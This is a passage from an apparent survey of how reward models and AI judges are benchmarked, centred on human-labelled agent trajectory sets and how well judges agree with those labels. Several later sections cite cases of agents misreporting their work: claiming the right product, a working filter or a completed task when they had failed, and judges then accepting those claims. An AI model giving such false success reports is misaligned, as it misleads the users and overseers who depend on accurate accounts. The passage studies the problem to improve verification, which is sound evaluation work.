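In 2025 the top model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, at 84.1. It scored above 96 on Safety and Focus but only 66.3 on instruction following. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model used as a judge, averaged 79.5 but scored much higher on Math (89.8 against 77.6). *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, June 2026) compared newer systems on RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs on difficult knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding questions. The Skill-RM judge consults a library of rubrics, checklists and tools as it grades.

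| Verifier | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Skill-RM (Qwen3.5-27B) with evidence specific to each item** | 86.0 | 91.5 | 89.7 |
| **Skill-RM (Qwen3.5-27B)** | 85.0 | 91.5 | 82.1 |
| **Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B** | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| **Qwen3.5-27B as a plain judge** | 81.1 | 89.8 | 80.8 |
| **GPT-4o as a plain judge** | 64.9 | 73.1 | 59.8 |

The lead on RewardBench 2 therefore moved by only one or two points in a year. With this many prompts, a score of 84 has a margin of error of about two points, so the top three rows are hard to separate. The table omits the strongest closed models of 2026. Li and colleagues tested several of them, but mainly on older sets. On 4,850 judgments from RewardBench, JudgeBench and HaluEval (a test of factual errors), GPT-5.6 Sol was 1.1 points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra, while the low-priced JEV was only 1.7 points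 less accurate.

A high average can also hide a serious weakness. IF-RewardBench, an instruction-following benchmark, measures how well a verifier's ranking of several answers matches the correct ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The Skywork model scores only 0.13, compared with 0.51 for Gemini 3 Flash. In *VERA* (2026), further training improved a judge in five of the six domains of RewardBench 2, but its accuracy in the sixth, Safety, fell from 81% to 50%.

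Papers that report "RewardBench 2" scores do not always run the same test. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the Ties subset because it does not fit a judge that picks one answer. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) also leaves out Ties. It counts any tie for the top score as an error, whereas Malik and colleagues give half credit for a two-way tie. *VERA* keeps Ties but scores only which answer the judge picks, so its averages are not comparable with the official ones. *RM-OPD* (2026) uses only Math and Safety and splits each item into three pairs, which raises the chance level from 25% to 50%.

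These choices can change how models rank. In the 2025 results, LMUnit-llama3.1-70b averages 80.5 and a smaller Skywork model based on Qwen3-8B averages 78.4. When Ties is excluded from the average, LMUnit falls to 78.5 and the Skywork model rises to 79.5.

### Three meanings of accuracy

A verifier's accuracy can mean how often it agrees with human preferences, identifies a known right answer, or correctly compares an answer with a reference solution. These three tasks require different abilities, and a good score on one is only weak evidence of how well the verifier does on the others.

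When the gold label is a human vote, nobody knows the highest possible score. The best result in PPE, from a combination of several judges, is 68.6%. That would be poor on arithmetic but may be close to the limit when each label is one stranger's vote. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) cite agreement of only about 63% between annotators on one widely used preference set. They argue that a single score cannot represent an answer that some people like and others dislike, and train a reward model that produces a range of scores instead. An accuracy test with one gold answer per pair cannot give credit for recognizing such disagreement.

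When one answer is objectively right, as in JudgeBench and most of RewardBench 2, the verifier has to work out which one. Malik and colleagues compared scores on RewardBench 2 and PPE for 17 reward models they had trained. RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.95 with scores on PPE's checkable half and 0.89 with scores on its human votes. Three of the 17 models were deliberately bad, trained on preference data with reversed labels. Without them, the correlations calculated from the published scores are 0.81 for checkable answers and 0.46 for human votes. The lower figure is very uncertain with 14 models, but it gives little reason to treat RewardBench 2 as a measure of what people prefer.

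A reference-based verifier receives the correct solution along with the response and decides whether the two match. This can be hard because the same answer can take different forms, such as "0.5" and "one half". *CompassVerifier* (2025) notes that programs that compare text patterns often fail because language models word their answers unpredictably. It introduces a benchmark, VerifierBench, and a family of models trained to do the comparison, which developers can also use as reward models. *VerifyBench* (2025) covers numbers, mathematical expressions, multiple-choice answers and short text, and has a separate hard version. These tests are closer to an agent verifier's job than pairwise ranking is, because each response gets its own verdict and a researcher can count wrong acceptances and wrong rejections.

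A judge needs much less reasoning when it has a reference answer. Li and colleagues found that JEV was within three points of GPT-6 Astra at deciding whether a reply's final answer matched a trusted reference. JEV was 7 to 28 points behind on questions about expert knowledge, code, mathematics and logic puzzles, where the judge had to derive the answer itself. Errors in the benchmark's labels do not explain the gap. Human reviewers examined 69 JudgeBench items where at least one of the two judges disputed the label. Without knowing which judge had given which verdict, they sided with GPT-6 Astra on 57 items and with JEV on one.

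A verifier tested with reference solutions may be less accurate without them. When Chen and colleagues gave Skill-RM evidence specific to each item, which could include references, constraints or the output of automatic checks, its accuracy rose by 7.6 points on JudgeBench but by only 1.0 on RewardBench 2. When they pasted such evidence straight into a plain judge's prompt, its score rose from 80.8 to 86.6 on JudgeBench but fell from 89.8 to 74.9 on RM-Bench. The effect of extra evidence depends on how the judge receives it, so a fair comparison also has to supply the evidence in the same way each time.

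### Weaknesses of the design

Reward models appear to detect deliberately induced errors more easily than natural ones. Malik and colleagues built versions of the Factuality domain with only natural errors, only induced errors, and a mixture, and reward models did worst on the version with only natural errors. Both kinds of error ranked the reward models similarly, with correlations above 0.85. Developers can therefore use induced errors with some confidence to choose between reward models, but would underestimate how many bad answers a model will miss if they relied on them for that. Natural errors made up a little under half of the final set because there were not enough of them to fill it.

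Labels made by models can also make a test easier. Malik and colleagues discarded the items on which GPT-4o and Claude disagreed, which removed many bad labels but probably also many of the items that are hardest to judge. The two models may also have made some of the same mistakes, which spot checks would catch only occasionally. This is a real concern because Kim and colleagues found that models often choose the same wrong answer, though nobody has measured how many Factuality labels are affected.

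Which models write the answers can favor some reward models over others. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. Each group of reward models ranked text from its own base model, or from that model's family, slightly higher than the other groups did. The preference remained when they compared reward models with the same training data. They therefore drew answers from 20 models, which reduces the advantage for any one family.

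A good score is harder to interpret when a benchmark overlaps with other evaluations. RewardBench took chat prompts from AlpacaEval and MT-Bench and code problems from an extension of HumanEval, all of which developers also use to test finished chatbots. The checkable half of PPE also overlaps with other evaluations. A reward model that saw those questions in training may do well on the benchmark and at selecting answers to them, without being better at judging answers to new questions. RewardBench 2 avoided this problem at first, but its prompts have been public since 2025. Domain-specific sets such as *LegalRewardBench* (2026) and *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), which covers long research reports, offer newer material.

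All these sets also guarantee at least one right answer. A judge choosing among four answers never has to reject all four, and Frick and colleagues removed prompts on which a model's answers were all wrong because no reward model could choose well there. But a weak agent often fails every attempt at a difficult task. Even a verifier with perfect ranking accuracy will then select a failure unless it can reject every attempt.

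The largest difference between these benchmarks and agent verification is that they grade short answers rather than an agent's run. RewardBench 2 uses single exchanges, and even the longest group of answers in RM-Bench averages only 720 tokens (word fragments). An agent's run may contain dozens of screenshots and actions, with the decisive mistake in one of them. A verifier can judge a text answer to a mathematics problem from the answer alone, but it can't judge a run from the agent's closing message alone. A reward model could therefore be excellent at finding errors in text and still accept a false success. Testing for that requires records of what agents did, labeled by people who have determined whether each task was accomplished.

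## How human-labelled trajectory sets are built

To measure how often a verifier accepts false successes, researchers need recorded runs that each have a trustworthy verdict. For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts label runs by web agents. In April 2026, Rosset and colleagues released CUAVerifierBench alongside their own grader, the Universal Verifier. In July, Sun and colleagues released OSReward, which also covers phones and desktop computers. The three groups followed similar steps but made different choices at nearly every one.

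| | AgentRewardBench | CUAVerifierBench | OSReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Labeled runs** | 1,302 | 140 in-house, 106 external | 1,019 |
| **Platforms** | web | web | web, Android, Windows, Ubuntu |
| **Agents** | GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3, Qwen2.5-VL | Fara-7B | agents built on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models |
| **Successes / failures** | 356 / 946 | 81 / 59 in-house, 17 / 89 external | 440 / 579 |
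| **Annotators** | six web-agent researchers | in-house experts, outside contractors | six graduate students, three senior reviewers |
| **Independent readers per run** | one for most runs | two in the external set | three |
| **Main labels** | success, side effects, repetition | outcome, process | success, then quality or type of failure |

The split between successes and failures in CUAVerifierBench can be calculated from its published error rates. The in-house set has only 59 failures, too few to confirm a very low false positive rate.

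### Choosing tasks and running agents

Lù and colleagues took their tasks from five existing web benchmarks, which range from shopping sites and forums to office software for IT departments. They grouped the tasks from WebArena, one of the five, by website and official grading method, then drew at most eight from each group so that no one kind would dominate. They left out the hardest level of the office tasks, which was beyond the agents of the time. Three of the four models attempted all 351 of the resulting tasks. Llama 3.3 skipped 100 visual tasks because it cannot read images, and repeated timeouts excluded two more, for a total of 1,302 runs across the four models.

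Sun and colleagues wrote new instructions for desktop and phone tasks and vetted existing ones for the web. Annotators checked each other's drafts and narrowed about 1,500 candidates to about 800, removing any that were ambiguous, unanswerable or reliant on things the environment did not contain. This screening also matters for the labels, because two careful annotators can disagree about an ambiguous task without either making a mistake. One to three agents then attempted each instruction.

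*CUARewardBench* reuses existing runs as well as tasks. The Youtu-Agent Team selected 272 runs from a public archive of attempts at OSWorld's desktop tasks, by seven agents in ten configurations. Reusing runs is much cheaper than running agents and makes it easy to compare human verdicts with those of OSWorld's own scripts. Sun and colleagues object that archived runs carry over any problems from the original collection, including instructions too vague for a definite verdict.

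CUAVerifierBench has the narrowest selection of runs. They all come from Fara-7B, a small Microsoft web agent, on tasks from Microsoft's own WebTailBench and the external Online-Mind2Web. A verifier's results on these runs are therefore weak evidence of how well it would grade a stronger agent.

### Discarding broken and unsuitable runs

Sun and colleagues used an automatic filter to remove runs with severe problems such as websites blocking the agent, network failures and frozen virtual machines, which left 1,128 runs for people to label. They kept runs in which the agent got past a block. As a result, a failed run in OSReward usually means that the agent failed, not the website. But the filter also removes many runs in which an agent works correctly until something outside its control stops it. Rosset and colleagues introduced their process label for such cases, and OSReward provides little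 evidence of how verifiers handle them.

Lù and colleagues discarded almost no runs, so AgentRewardBench includes many that ran out of steps. Rosset and colleagues counted 707 of these, more than half of the set, and the annotators had labeled 663 of them failures. A verifier could reject all 707 without reading them and be right 94% of the time. The 663 failures make up 70% of all failures in the set. An agent that runs out of steps has usually not declared the task complete, so most of the failures that a verifier could mistake for successes are among the other 283.

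*CUARewardBench* includes only runs of fewer than 25 steps, to save annotators time. It also excludes tasks that no agent completed or that eight or more of the ten configurations completed. These limits give a balanced set of moderate difficulty, but they leave out long runs and failures on the hardest tasks. In OSReward, where runs can reach 100 steps, failed runs are markedly longer than successful ones. A verifier's false positive rate could therefore be lower on *CUARewardBench* than on a new, difficult benchmark.

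### Deciding what counts as success

Before labeling starts, someone has to define success. Lù and colleagues asked whether the agent's actions were "successful in achieving the goal" and relied on their experts' knowledge of the tasks. The other groups wrote more detailed rules, and the same run can pass under one group's rules and fail under another's.

Suppose a user asks an agent to read out an email, and the agent does so but then deletes it. An annotator for AgentRewardBench could record a success and separately flag a side effect. OSReward's guidelines also count the run as a success, but give it the lowest score for alignment, a separate rating of how well the actions matched what the user wanted. Annotators for CUARewardBench would fail the run because the user now has to recover the email. Rosset and colleagues would also fail it, since they assume that users do not forgive unrequested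 changes.

Unsupported answers cause a similar problem. Sun and colleagues fail a correct answer if the agent never obtained or checked it in the environment. This rule makes more sense for training, where rewarding a lucky guess would teach the agent to guess, though someone who only wants the right answer might call it too strict. Rosset and colleagues also fail claims with no basis in the evidence, but they allow some inferences from absence. For example, they accept an agent's report that a business doesn't offer online booking if the agent looked through the whole website and found no booking page.

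Rosset and colleagues ask whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, so they have to decide how strict that user is. Their imagined user accepts $5.95 rounded to $6, and accepts a different booking site if the main aim was to get a table. Other people could reasonably choose different standards, and a verifier that follows those will lose points on the benchmark even if it correctly identifies what the agent did in every run.

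The fairest solution is to give the verifier the same rule as the annotators. Sun and colleagues do this by including the rule about unsupported answers in every judge's prompt. If a judge isn't given the rule, a low score could mean that it missed what happened or that it applied a different standard of success from the annotators.

### Labeling runs and settling disagreements

Annotators for OSReward first used the applications to learn what each one could do. They then went through each run step by step, reading every screenshot, action and stated reason, and had to explain their verdict in writing. If the run failed, they also recorded what had gone wrong, such as a bad plan or a misread screen. Annotators for AgentRewardBench worked in a similar interface and could open the website itself when the screenshots were not enough, so their verdicts may sometimes depend on evidence that is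 not available to a judge limited to the recorded run.

Three people independently labeled each of the 1,128 OSReward runs. All three agreed on 75% of them, and two senior reviewers examined the other 282 together and decided the verdicts. The reviewers did not have to follow the majority, which is sensible for false successes because only one annotator may have noticed a missing step. The annotators' written reasons help the reviewers find such steps.

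Sun and colleagues discarded 109 of the 1,128 runs that had remaining quality problems instead of forcing a label, leaving 1,019. The whole process, including a later check of the hard cases, took about 800 hours, or 47 minutes per released run. Three readings of each of the original 1,128 runs make 3,384 in total, so each reading took less than 15 minutes on average.

The other groups settled disagreements differently. Lù and colleagues had annotators discuss ambiguous runs until they reached a clear verdict. For the external part of CUAVerifierBench, Rosset and colleagues took a majority vote on the outcome and brought in a third person to break ties. For the process label, they applied their 0.8 cutoff to the median of the annotators' rubric scores. The two annotators' scores had a correlation of 0.62 and differed by 0.21 on average, so people with similar opinions of a run often ended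 up on opposite sides of the cutoff.

After labeling, Sun and colleagues created a harder subset called OSReward-Hard. They re-examined 373 candidates, mostly runs on which annotators had disagreed, and kept 284. They returned the rest to the full set, either because the disagreement did not reflect real difficulty or to get a certain mix of platforms and outcomes in the subset. About 70% of the 284 runs are failures, many of which read like completed tasks. Accuracy is therefore less informative on this subset than recall and fail recall.

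### How far annotators agree

Lù and colleagues report 89.3% agreement on whether a run succeeded, but a second person labeled only GPT-4o's runs on WebArena, which are at most 100 of the 1,302 runs. The 3,906 annotations they mention are answers to three questions about each run, not labels from three people. Agreement could easily differ for the other agents and benchmarks.

Agreement between annotators can vary from agent to agent. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) introduces a test of how well desktop agents recover from their mistakes. A second annotator labeled 30% of the runs by each of three agents, and the two annotators agreed on 98.6% of these runs for OpenCUA-72B but only 89.2% for EvoCUA-32B. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), two to four graduate students labeled each of 931 phone runs, and pairs of annotators agreed 88.4% of the time.

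Raw agreement is hard to compare across sets with different success rates, so the table below also gives agreement corrected for chance. Entries marked "calculated" are estimates based on raw agreement and the success rate.

| Set | Runs compared | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AgentRewardBench** | GPT-4o on WebArena | 89.3% | about 0.78 (calculated) |
| **CUAVerifierBench, outcome** | external set | 79.6% | 0.57 |
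| **CUAVerifierBench, process** | external set | 72.8% | 0.45 |
| **OSReward** | all 1,128 runs | 83.3% | about 0.66 (calculated) |
| ***Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*** | all 931 runs | 88.4% | about 0.77 (calculated) |
| ***Latent Failure, Distant Repair*** | 30% samples from three agents | 89.2% to 98.6% | 0.77 to 0.88 |

Sun and colleagues report a higher figure for OSReward, a "calibrated" Krippendorff's alpha of 0.797. Alpha is similar to kappa but works with any number of raters:

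alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

All three annotators agree on 75% of trajectories and split two to one on the other 25%. In a two-to-one split, one of the three pairs agrees, so pairwise agreement is 75% + 25%/3 = 83.3%, which matches the paper, and observed disagreement is 16.7%. With 43% successes and 57% failures, chance disagreement is 2 × 0.43 × 0.57 = 49%, so alpha is 1 − 0.167/0.49 = 0.66. A different mix of successes and failures could not explain the gap, because chance disagreement between two labels is at most 50%, which limits alpha to 0.67.

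The paper does not explain the calibration where it gives the figure, and cites only Krippendorff's description of the statistic. Excluding the 109 discarded runs would not raise alpha enough to explain the calibrated figure. Even if annotators had disagreed about all of them, alpha for the remaining 1,019 would be about 0.77. Until Sun and colleagues explain the calibration, 0.66 is the better figure to compare with other sets. It describes only the first round of labeling, and the final labels should be better because senior reviewers examined the disputed runs.

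Agreement also gives a rough idea of how many labels are wrong when only one person reads each run. If two annotators make independent mistakes at the same rate e, they disagree on 2e(1 − e) of the runs. For AgentRewardBench, 10.7% disagreement implies that each annotator is wrong about 6% of the time, so a perfect verifier would appear to be about 94% accurate. This error rate is high enough to obscure small differences between judges, but it does not explain why none of the judges tested in AgentRewardBench reached 70% precision.

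By the same calculation, each OSReward annotator would be wrong about 9% of the time, and all three would make the same mistake on roughly one run in the whole set. The second figure is probably too low, because it assumes that annotators make mistakes independently. If an agent filters a list correctly, picks the wrong item and confidently reports success, the same details can mislead all three annotators.

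### When annotators see the verifier's verdict

A study by Rosset and colleagues shows how readily people miss such failures and how hard it is to correct their mistakes without biasing the labels. Contractors managed by Browserbase, an outside company, first practiced on ten runs with known labels. They then judged the 106 runs in the external set in two stages. In the blind stage, they saw the task, the run and the Universal Verifier's list of criteria, but no scores. In the informed stage, they saw the verifier's verdict and scores and said whether they agreed.

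The annotators changed 34 of their outcome judgments, or 16.6%. In 31 cases they changed a success to a failure, which matched the verifier's judgment. Two other changes brought them into agreement with the verifier, and one put them in disagreement with it. The verifier's kappa with the combined human labels rose from 0.39 to 0.63. Readers can recover the counts behind this increase from the published rates.

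| | Blind labels | Informed labels |
|---|---|---|
| **Successes according to people** | 29 | 17 |
| **Successes the verifier accepted** | 11 | 11 |
| **Successes the verifier rejected** | 18 | 6 |
| **Failures the verifier accepted** | 4 | 4 |

The verifier accepted the same 15 runs both times, so all of the improvement came from people changing their labels. Fara-7B's human-labelled success rate fell from 27% to 16%.

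Many of these changes probably corrected real oversights. One annotator described several cases where they had initially given the agent credit because most of its work looked right. In a task about maps of Brooklyn neighborhoods, the agent found the right page and extracted the names of the maps but never gave the list to the user. In another, it had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met certain conditions. It set the filters correctly but chose a car even though a cheaper one was visible in the results. In a third, it listed services at a UPS location that sounded plausible but appeared nowhere in the screenshots.

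Anyone can check these mistakes once someone has pointed them out, and a label that ignores them is worse. The annotators still disagreed with the verifier's verdict on ten runs after reading the reasons for it.

But anchoring, the tendency to move toward an opinion one has just seen, would produce the same pattern. The annotators had to agree or disagree with a detailed argument, which is easier than grading the run again. Rosset and colleagues could have tested for anchoring by sometimes showing a deliberately wrong verdict, or by asking new annotators to judge the disputed runs without seeing the verifier's verdict. Without such a check, it is unclear how many of the 34 changes were corrections.

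This uncertainty affects the paper's main claim, that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. On the external set, the claim holds only with the informed labels. The verifier's kappa with those labels, averaged over three runs, is 0.58, and the two annotators' kappa with each other is between 0.53 and 0.57. With the blind labels, the verifier's kappa is 0.39 and the annotators' is 0.57.

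The informed labels also give the Universal Verifier an advantage over its competitors. Rosset and colleagues used the same labels to score WebVoyager's judge and WebJudge, but the annotators never saw those judges' reasons, so they could not be persuaded by them. The Universal Verifier also does best on the in-house set, but this is not an independent test because its designers used that set to improve it over dozens of experiments.

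Raw agreement between annotators on the outcome rose from 79.6% to 82.5% after they saw the verifier's verdict. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, fell from 0.57 to 0.53 because the annotators labeled fewer runs successful, which made them more likely to agree by chance. Raw agreement on the process label stayed at 72.8% after they saw the verifier's reasons.

Even the blind labels are not fully independent of the verifier, because annotators used its criteria. Rosset and colleagues found that earlier versions of their system often invented requirements. For a task about finding a concert and songs by the performers, an old rubric also required ticket information and web links that the user had not asked for. Annotators given a rubric like that could wrongly fail a good run for the same reason as the verifier, and the benchmark would count this as agreement. *Latent Failure, Distant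 Repair* has a similar weakness, since its annotators read the judge's rubric rules before labeling. A shared definition of success is useful, but a list of criteria for one task already contains much of the verifier's interpretation of that task.

### Labels that a model proposes

Some researchers save time by having a model propose each label and a person check it. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) used this method to build a test set for guards, which are models that decide whether an agent's next action would break a rule, such as a $500 limit on transfers. Claude Sonnet 5 proposed a label for each case, and a program separately checked the rule. A case stayed in the set only if the program reached a definite verdict and one human reviewer approved the model's label. If the reviewer rejected the label, the researchers discarded the case instead of correcting the label.

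A reviewer later labeled 100 of the cases without seeing the existing labels and agreed with 98 of them, for a kappa of 0.96. That is much higher than the agreement on whole runs, partly because checking a spending limit is easier than deciding whether an agent found the best available car. It is also higher because Shang and colleagues had already removed cases that the program could not decide and those where the reviewer disagreed with the model. They note that the result measures one person's agreement with the labels, not the labels' accuracy.

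Discarding rejected labels also biases the set in a way that a high kappa would not reveal. When Sonnet 5 mislabels a case, the reviewer either catches the error, which removes the case, or misses it, which leaves the wrong label in the set. Either way, the test does not count the mistake against Sonnet 5. A comparison of judges on such a set will therefore overstate the accuracy of Sonnet 5, and probably of other models that make similar mistakes.

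The model's mistakes may also be mostly missed violations. In the separate training data, the program and Sonnet 5 both gave a definite verdict on 3,036 records and disagreed on 191. In 180 of those, the program reported a violation and the model reported none. Shang and colleagues have not checked which was right in every case, but if the program usually was, a reviewer who tends to trust the model would approve too many violations. Whole runs have no program to check the model's verdicts against, so independent human labels are worth the extra cost there.

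### Who checks the human labels

Sun and colleagues found mistakes in their own labels when they prepared OSReward-Hard. Reviewers re-examined the 373 candidates and corrected 18 wrong verdicts, or about 5%. Most of the candidates were runs on which annotators had disagreed, so the error rate in the rest of the set is probably lower. But the 18 errors had remained after three independent readings and, in many cases, a senior review.

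Rosset and colleagues independently checked some of the human labels in AgentRewardBench. One of their experts read a random sample of 30 high-quality runs that had ended within the step limit and that the original annotators had labeled successful, and rejected eight. In one of them, the agent had to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot but chose a listing with a phone screenshot, an error the original annotators plainly overlooked. Other rejections could reflect the stricter rules that Rosset and colleagues apply, for example to unrequested changes.

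The reported false positive rate of 27% (8 out of 30) is one minus precision, because people had accepted all 30 runs. If the same 27% applied to all 312 accepted runs that ended within the limit, about 83 would actually be failures. Adding them to the 946 runs already labeled as failures gives 1,029, so the false positive rate of the human labels would be about 8%.

Both figures are rough. With a sample of 30, the share of disputed acceptances could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 44%. The expert also knew that the earlier annotators had accepted every run, and could find only wrong acceptances because the sample contained no rejected runs. But even 14% would matter when measuring precision. A judge that correctly rejected those runs would get no credit, and a judge that accepted them would look better than it is.

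Most of the checks in these projects begin with a disagreement. OSReward's senior reviewers looked mainly at runs on which annotators disagreed, and CUAVerifierBench's contractors reconsidered their verdict when the verifier's differed. If all the verdicts on a run are wrong in the same way, neither process finds the mistake. The change from 29 to 17 successes suggests that this is a real risk, because the combined label must have changed on at least 12 of the 106 runs.

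A better check would have new readers review a random sample of the runs on which everyone agreed, especially the accepted ones, without seeing the existing labels. For OSReward, reviewing 100 runs would take about 24 hours at the project's average pace, or 3% of the time already spent. If the new readers found no mistakes in those 100 runs, the error rate among unanimous labels would probably be below 3%.

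## How often automatic judges match the human labels

Researchers can use human-labeled runs to count how often a judge accepts failures and rejects successes. Lù and colleagues did this in 2025 for 12 judges on AgentRewardBench. The judges used five language models and received different versions of each run, such as a screenshot of the final web page or an accessibility tree, a text outline of the page's elements. The most precise judge, GPT-4o with the accessibility tree, had a precision of 69.8%, so about 30% of the runs it accepted were failures. It also rejected 17% of the true successes.

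Only 27% of the runs in AgentRewardBench are successes. With that success rate, the judge's precision and recall imply that it accepted about 14% of the failed runs. But most of the failed runs ran out of steps, and those are easy to reject. If the judge rejected all of them, it accepted about 45% of the other failures.

Lù and colleagues also compared the success rates that this judge and the human experts gave each agent. These are the results on WebArena:

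| Agent | Success rate according to experts | Success rate according to the GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet** | 55.1% | 64.1% |
| **GPT-4o** | 42.3% | 50.0% |
| **Qwen2.5-VL** | 33.3% | 52.6% |
| **Llama 3.3** | 22.4% | 27.6% |

The judge overrated all four agents, but by very different amounts. It scored Qwen2.5-VL slightly above GPT-4o, while the experts scored Qwen2.5-VL 9 points below GPT-4o. On the office tasks of WorkArena++, the same judge underrated two of the four agents, so no single correction would work for both benchmarks.

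The 70% limit on precision no longer holds. *To Jev or Not to Jev*, a 2026 comparison of judges, reports that newer generative judges (ones that write out their verdicts) had 77% to 89% precision on AgentRewardBench data, but only 35% to 65% recall. Recall divided by precision is the number of successes a judge reports for each true success. For the 2025 GPT-4o judge this is 0.83 / 0.70, or 1.19, so it reported 19% too many successes. For the newer judges it is at most 0.65 / 0.77, or 0.84, so they all reported at least 16% too few.

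The input may explain this change as much as the models do. The newer judges saw no screenshots, and the test cut the agent's reasoning to 400 characters per step and the final page's accessibility tree to 12,000 characters. A judge might reject a successful run because the evidence was missing. But Kev-4B, a small "decision model", received the same input and more often made the opposite error of accepting failed runs, with 88.0% recall and 65.3% precision. Both results depend on the threshold for accepting a run, here a 50% chance of success, which a developer could change.

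### OSReward and its hard cases

OSReward gives a clearer comparison of models because all 27 judges received the same input. The table shows six of them, plus a hypothetical judge that rejects every run.

| Judge | Full set: accuracy | Full set: recall | Full set: fail recall | Hard set: accuracy | Hard set: recall | Hard set: fail recall | Hard set: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
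| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 89.7% | 91.1% | 88.9% | 69.7% | 69.8% | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| **GPT-5.5** | 89.5% | 91.8% | 87.8% | 67.3% | 66.3% | 67.7% | 67.0% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 87.7% | 97.5% | 80.3% | 59.2% | 90.7% | 45.5% | 68.1% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 83.9% | 73.0% | 92.2% | 63.0% | 30.2% | 77.3% | 53.8% |
| **GPT-4o** | 81.0% | 96.8% | 69.0% | 39.4% | 90.7% | 17.2% | 53.9% |
| **Qwen3-VL-30B** | 69.4% | 99.8% | 46.3% | 31.1% | 98.8% | 1.5% | 50.2% |
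| **Rejects every run** | 56.8% | 0% | 100% | 69.7% | 0% | 100% | 50.0% |

Claude Opus 4.8 has the highest accuracy on the full set, but its lead is too small to mean much. With 1,019 runs, each score has a margin of error of about two points, and Claude Opus 4.6 is slightly ahead on balanced accuracy.

Sun and colleagues describe about 90% accuracy as a common working standard for reward models used in training. That can still be too low when the agent being graded rarely succeeds. If an agent succeeded on 10% of tasks and Claude Opus 4.8 judged its runs with the same error rates as on the full set, slightly more than half of the runs Claude accepted would be failures.

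The hard set has 86 successes and 198 failures, so a judge that rejected every run would be 69.7% accurate, the same as Claude Opus 4.8. But Claude Opus 4.8 identified 60 of the 86 successes, and its balanced accuracy is 69.7%, compared with 50% for rejecting every run. GPT-5.2 is more accurate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the hard set because it rejects more runs, but it accepts only 30% of the successes and its balanced accuracy is 14 points lower.

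Even for Claude Opus 4.8, an acceptance on the hard set is weak evidence of success. It accepted 60 of the failures and 60 of the successes, so its precision there was 50%.

Nearly all the difference between many of these judges comes from the hard runs. Calculating from the full-set and hard-set results, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-4o were each right on about 97% of the other 735 runs, but GPT-4o was 30 points worse on the hard set. Accuracy on the full set therefore depends heavily on the share of hard runs, which is 28% here. On a benchmark with few hard runs, GPT-4o would score almost as well as Claude Opus 4.8.

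The newest models in this comparison date from spring 2026, so later ones may score higher. GPT-5.5, one of those models, also did slightly better with more reasoning effort, reaching 90.4% on the full set.

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate verifier, which searches a recording for evidence before giving a verdict. Using Gemini 3.1 Pro, it beat the previous top accuracy on the hard set with 73.1%, but its balanced accuracy was 69.2%, about the same as that of Claude Opus 4.8. These figures imply that it rejected about 79% of the failures and accepted only 59% of the successes.

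With the smaller Gemini 3 Flash, VeriCUA was 70.4% accurate on the hard set, compared with 57.0% for the same model as a plain judge under OSReward's protocol. Balanced accuracy rose much less, from 65.2% to 68.3%. Most of the accuracy gain came from rejecting more runs in a set where 70% are failures. On the full set, VeriCUA scored 87.2% and the plain judge 87.0%.

### The bias toward acceptance

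On average, the 27 judges in OSReward accepted 23% of the failed runs and rejected 7% of the successful ones. Sun and colleagues used a vision-language model to sort the judges' mistakes by type and had people check the results. In two-thirds of all errors, the judge accepted an incomplete task. Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections three to one overall, and about two to one among the strongest judges.

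When judges err, they often pass a run that failed. They rely heavily on the agent's own account of the run, so they can miss a skipped step if the closing message is confident. In one OSReward run, the agent never ran the "git status" command that the task required. In another, it entered a plausible spreadsheet formula and saved the file, but the result was zero even though the source data were visibly nonzero.

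Lù and colleagues found similar mistakes in AgentRewardBench. A user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row but wrote that it had chosen the right one, and the judge agreed. In a longer office task, an agent tried several times to apply a search filter and failed each time, but reported that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim in its reasoning and accepted the run.

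A run that looks almost complete can also mislead a judge. One user wanted the shortest driving time between two places in Pittsburgh. The agent found the time but told the user the task was impossible. The judge detected the travel time on the screen and accepted the run.

The bias toward accepting failures is common but not universal. In Sun and colleagues' results, GPT-5.2 rejected about 119 successes and accepted about 45 failures, so wrong acceptances of every type made up 27% of its errors. This contradicts their statement that accepting an incomplete task is the leading error of every judge, at 48% or more of its mistakes. The statement may hold for the seven judges whose errors they show in detail. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* examined the hardest cases for two underlying models and found that one mostly rejected good runs while the other mostly accepted bad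 ones.

Training can change which errors a judge makes. Sun and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter reward model, OS-Shepherd-9B, on judgments that several strong judges agreed on, with extra training on false successes. The underlying Qwen model accepted 40% of OSReward's failed runs and rejected 1% of the successful ones, while OS-Shepherd-9B accepted 14% and rejected 13%. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.4% to 86.3%, so the training did more than make the model stricter. OS-Shepherd-9B still accepted 42% of the failures in the hard set.

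On OSWorld, 88% of the disagreements between eight judges and the benchmark's scripts were runs that the judges accepted and the scripts rejected. The scripts may have wrongly rejected some of those runs, so 88% is probably too high an estimate of the judges' bias toward accepting runs.

### Grading successful runs

Judges are much worse at deciding how well an agent completed a task than at deciding whether it did. In OSReward, people graded the successful runs for efficiency (how few steps the agent wasted) and alignment (whether it avoided actions the user had not asked for). A judge could get 87% of the alignment grades right by always giving the top one. Sun and colleagues therefore use macro-recall, which averages the judge's accuracy across the human grade levels. A judge that always gave the same grade would score 50%.

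| Judge | Alignment | Efficiency |
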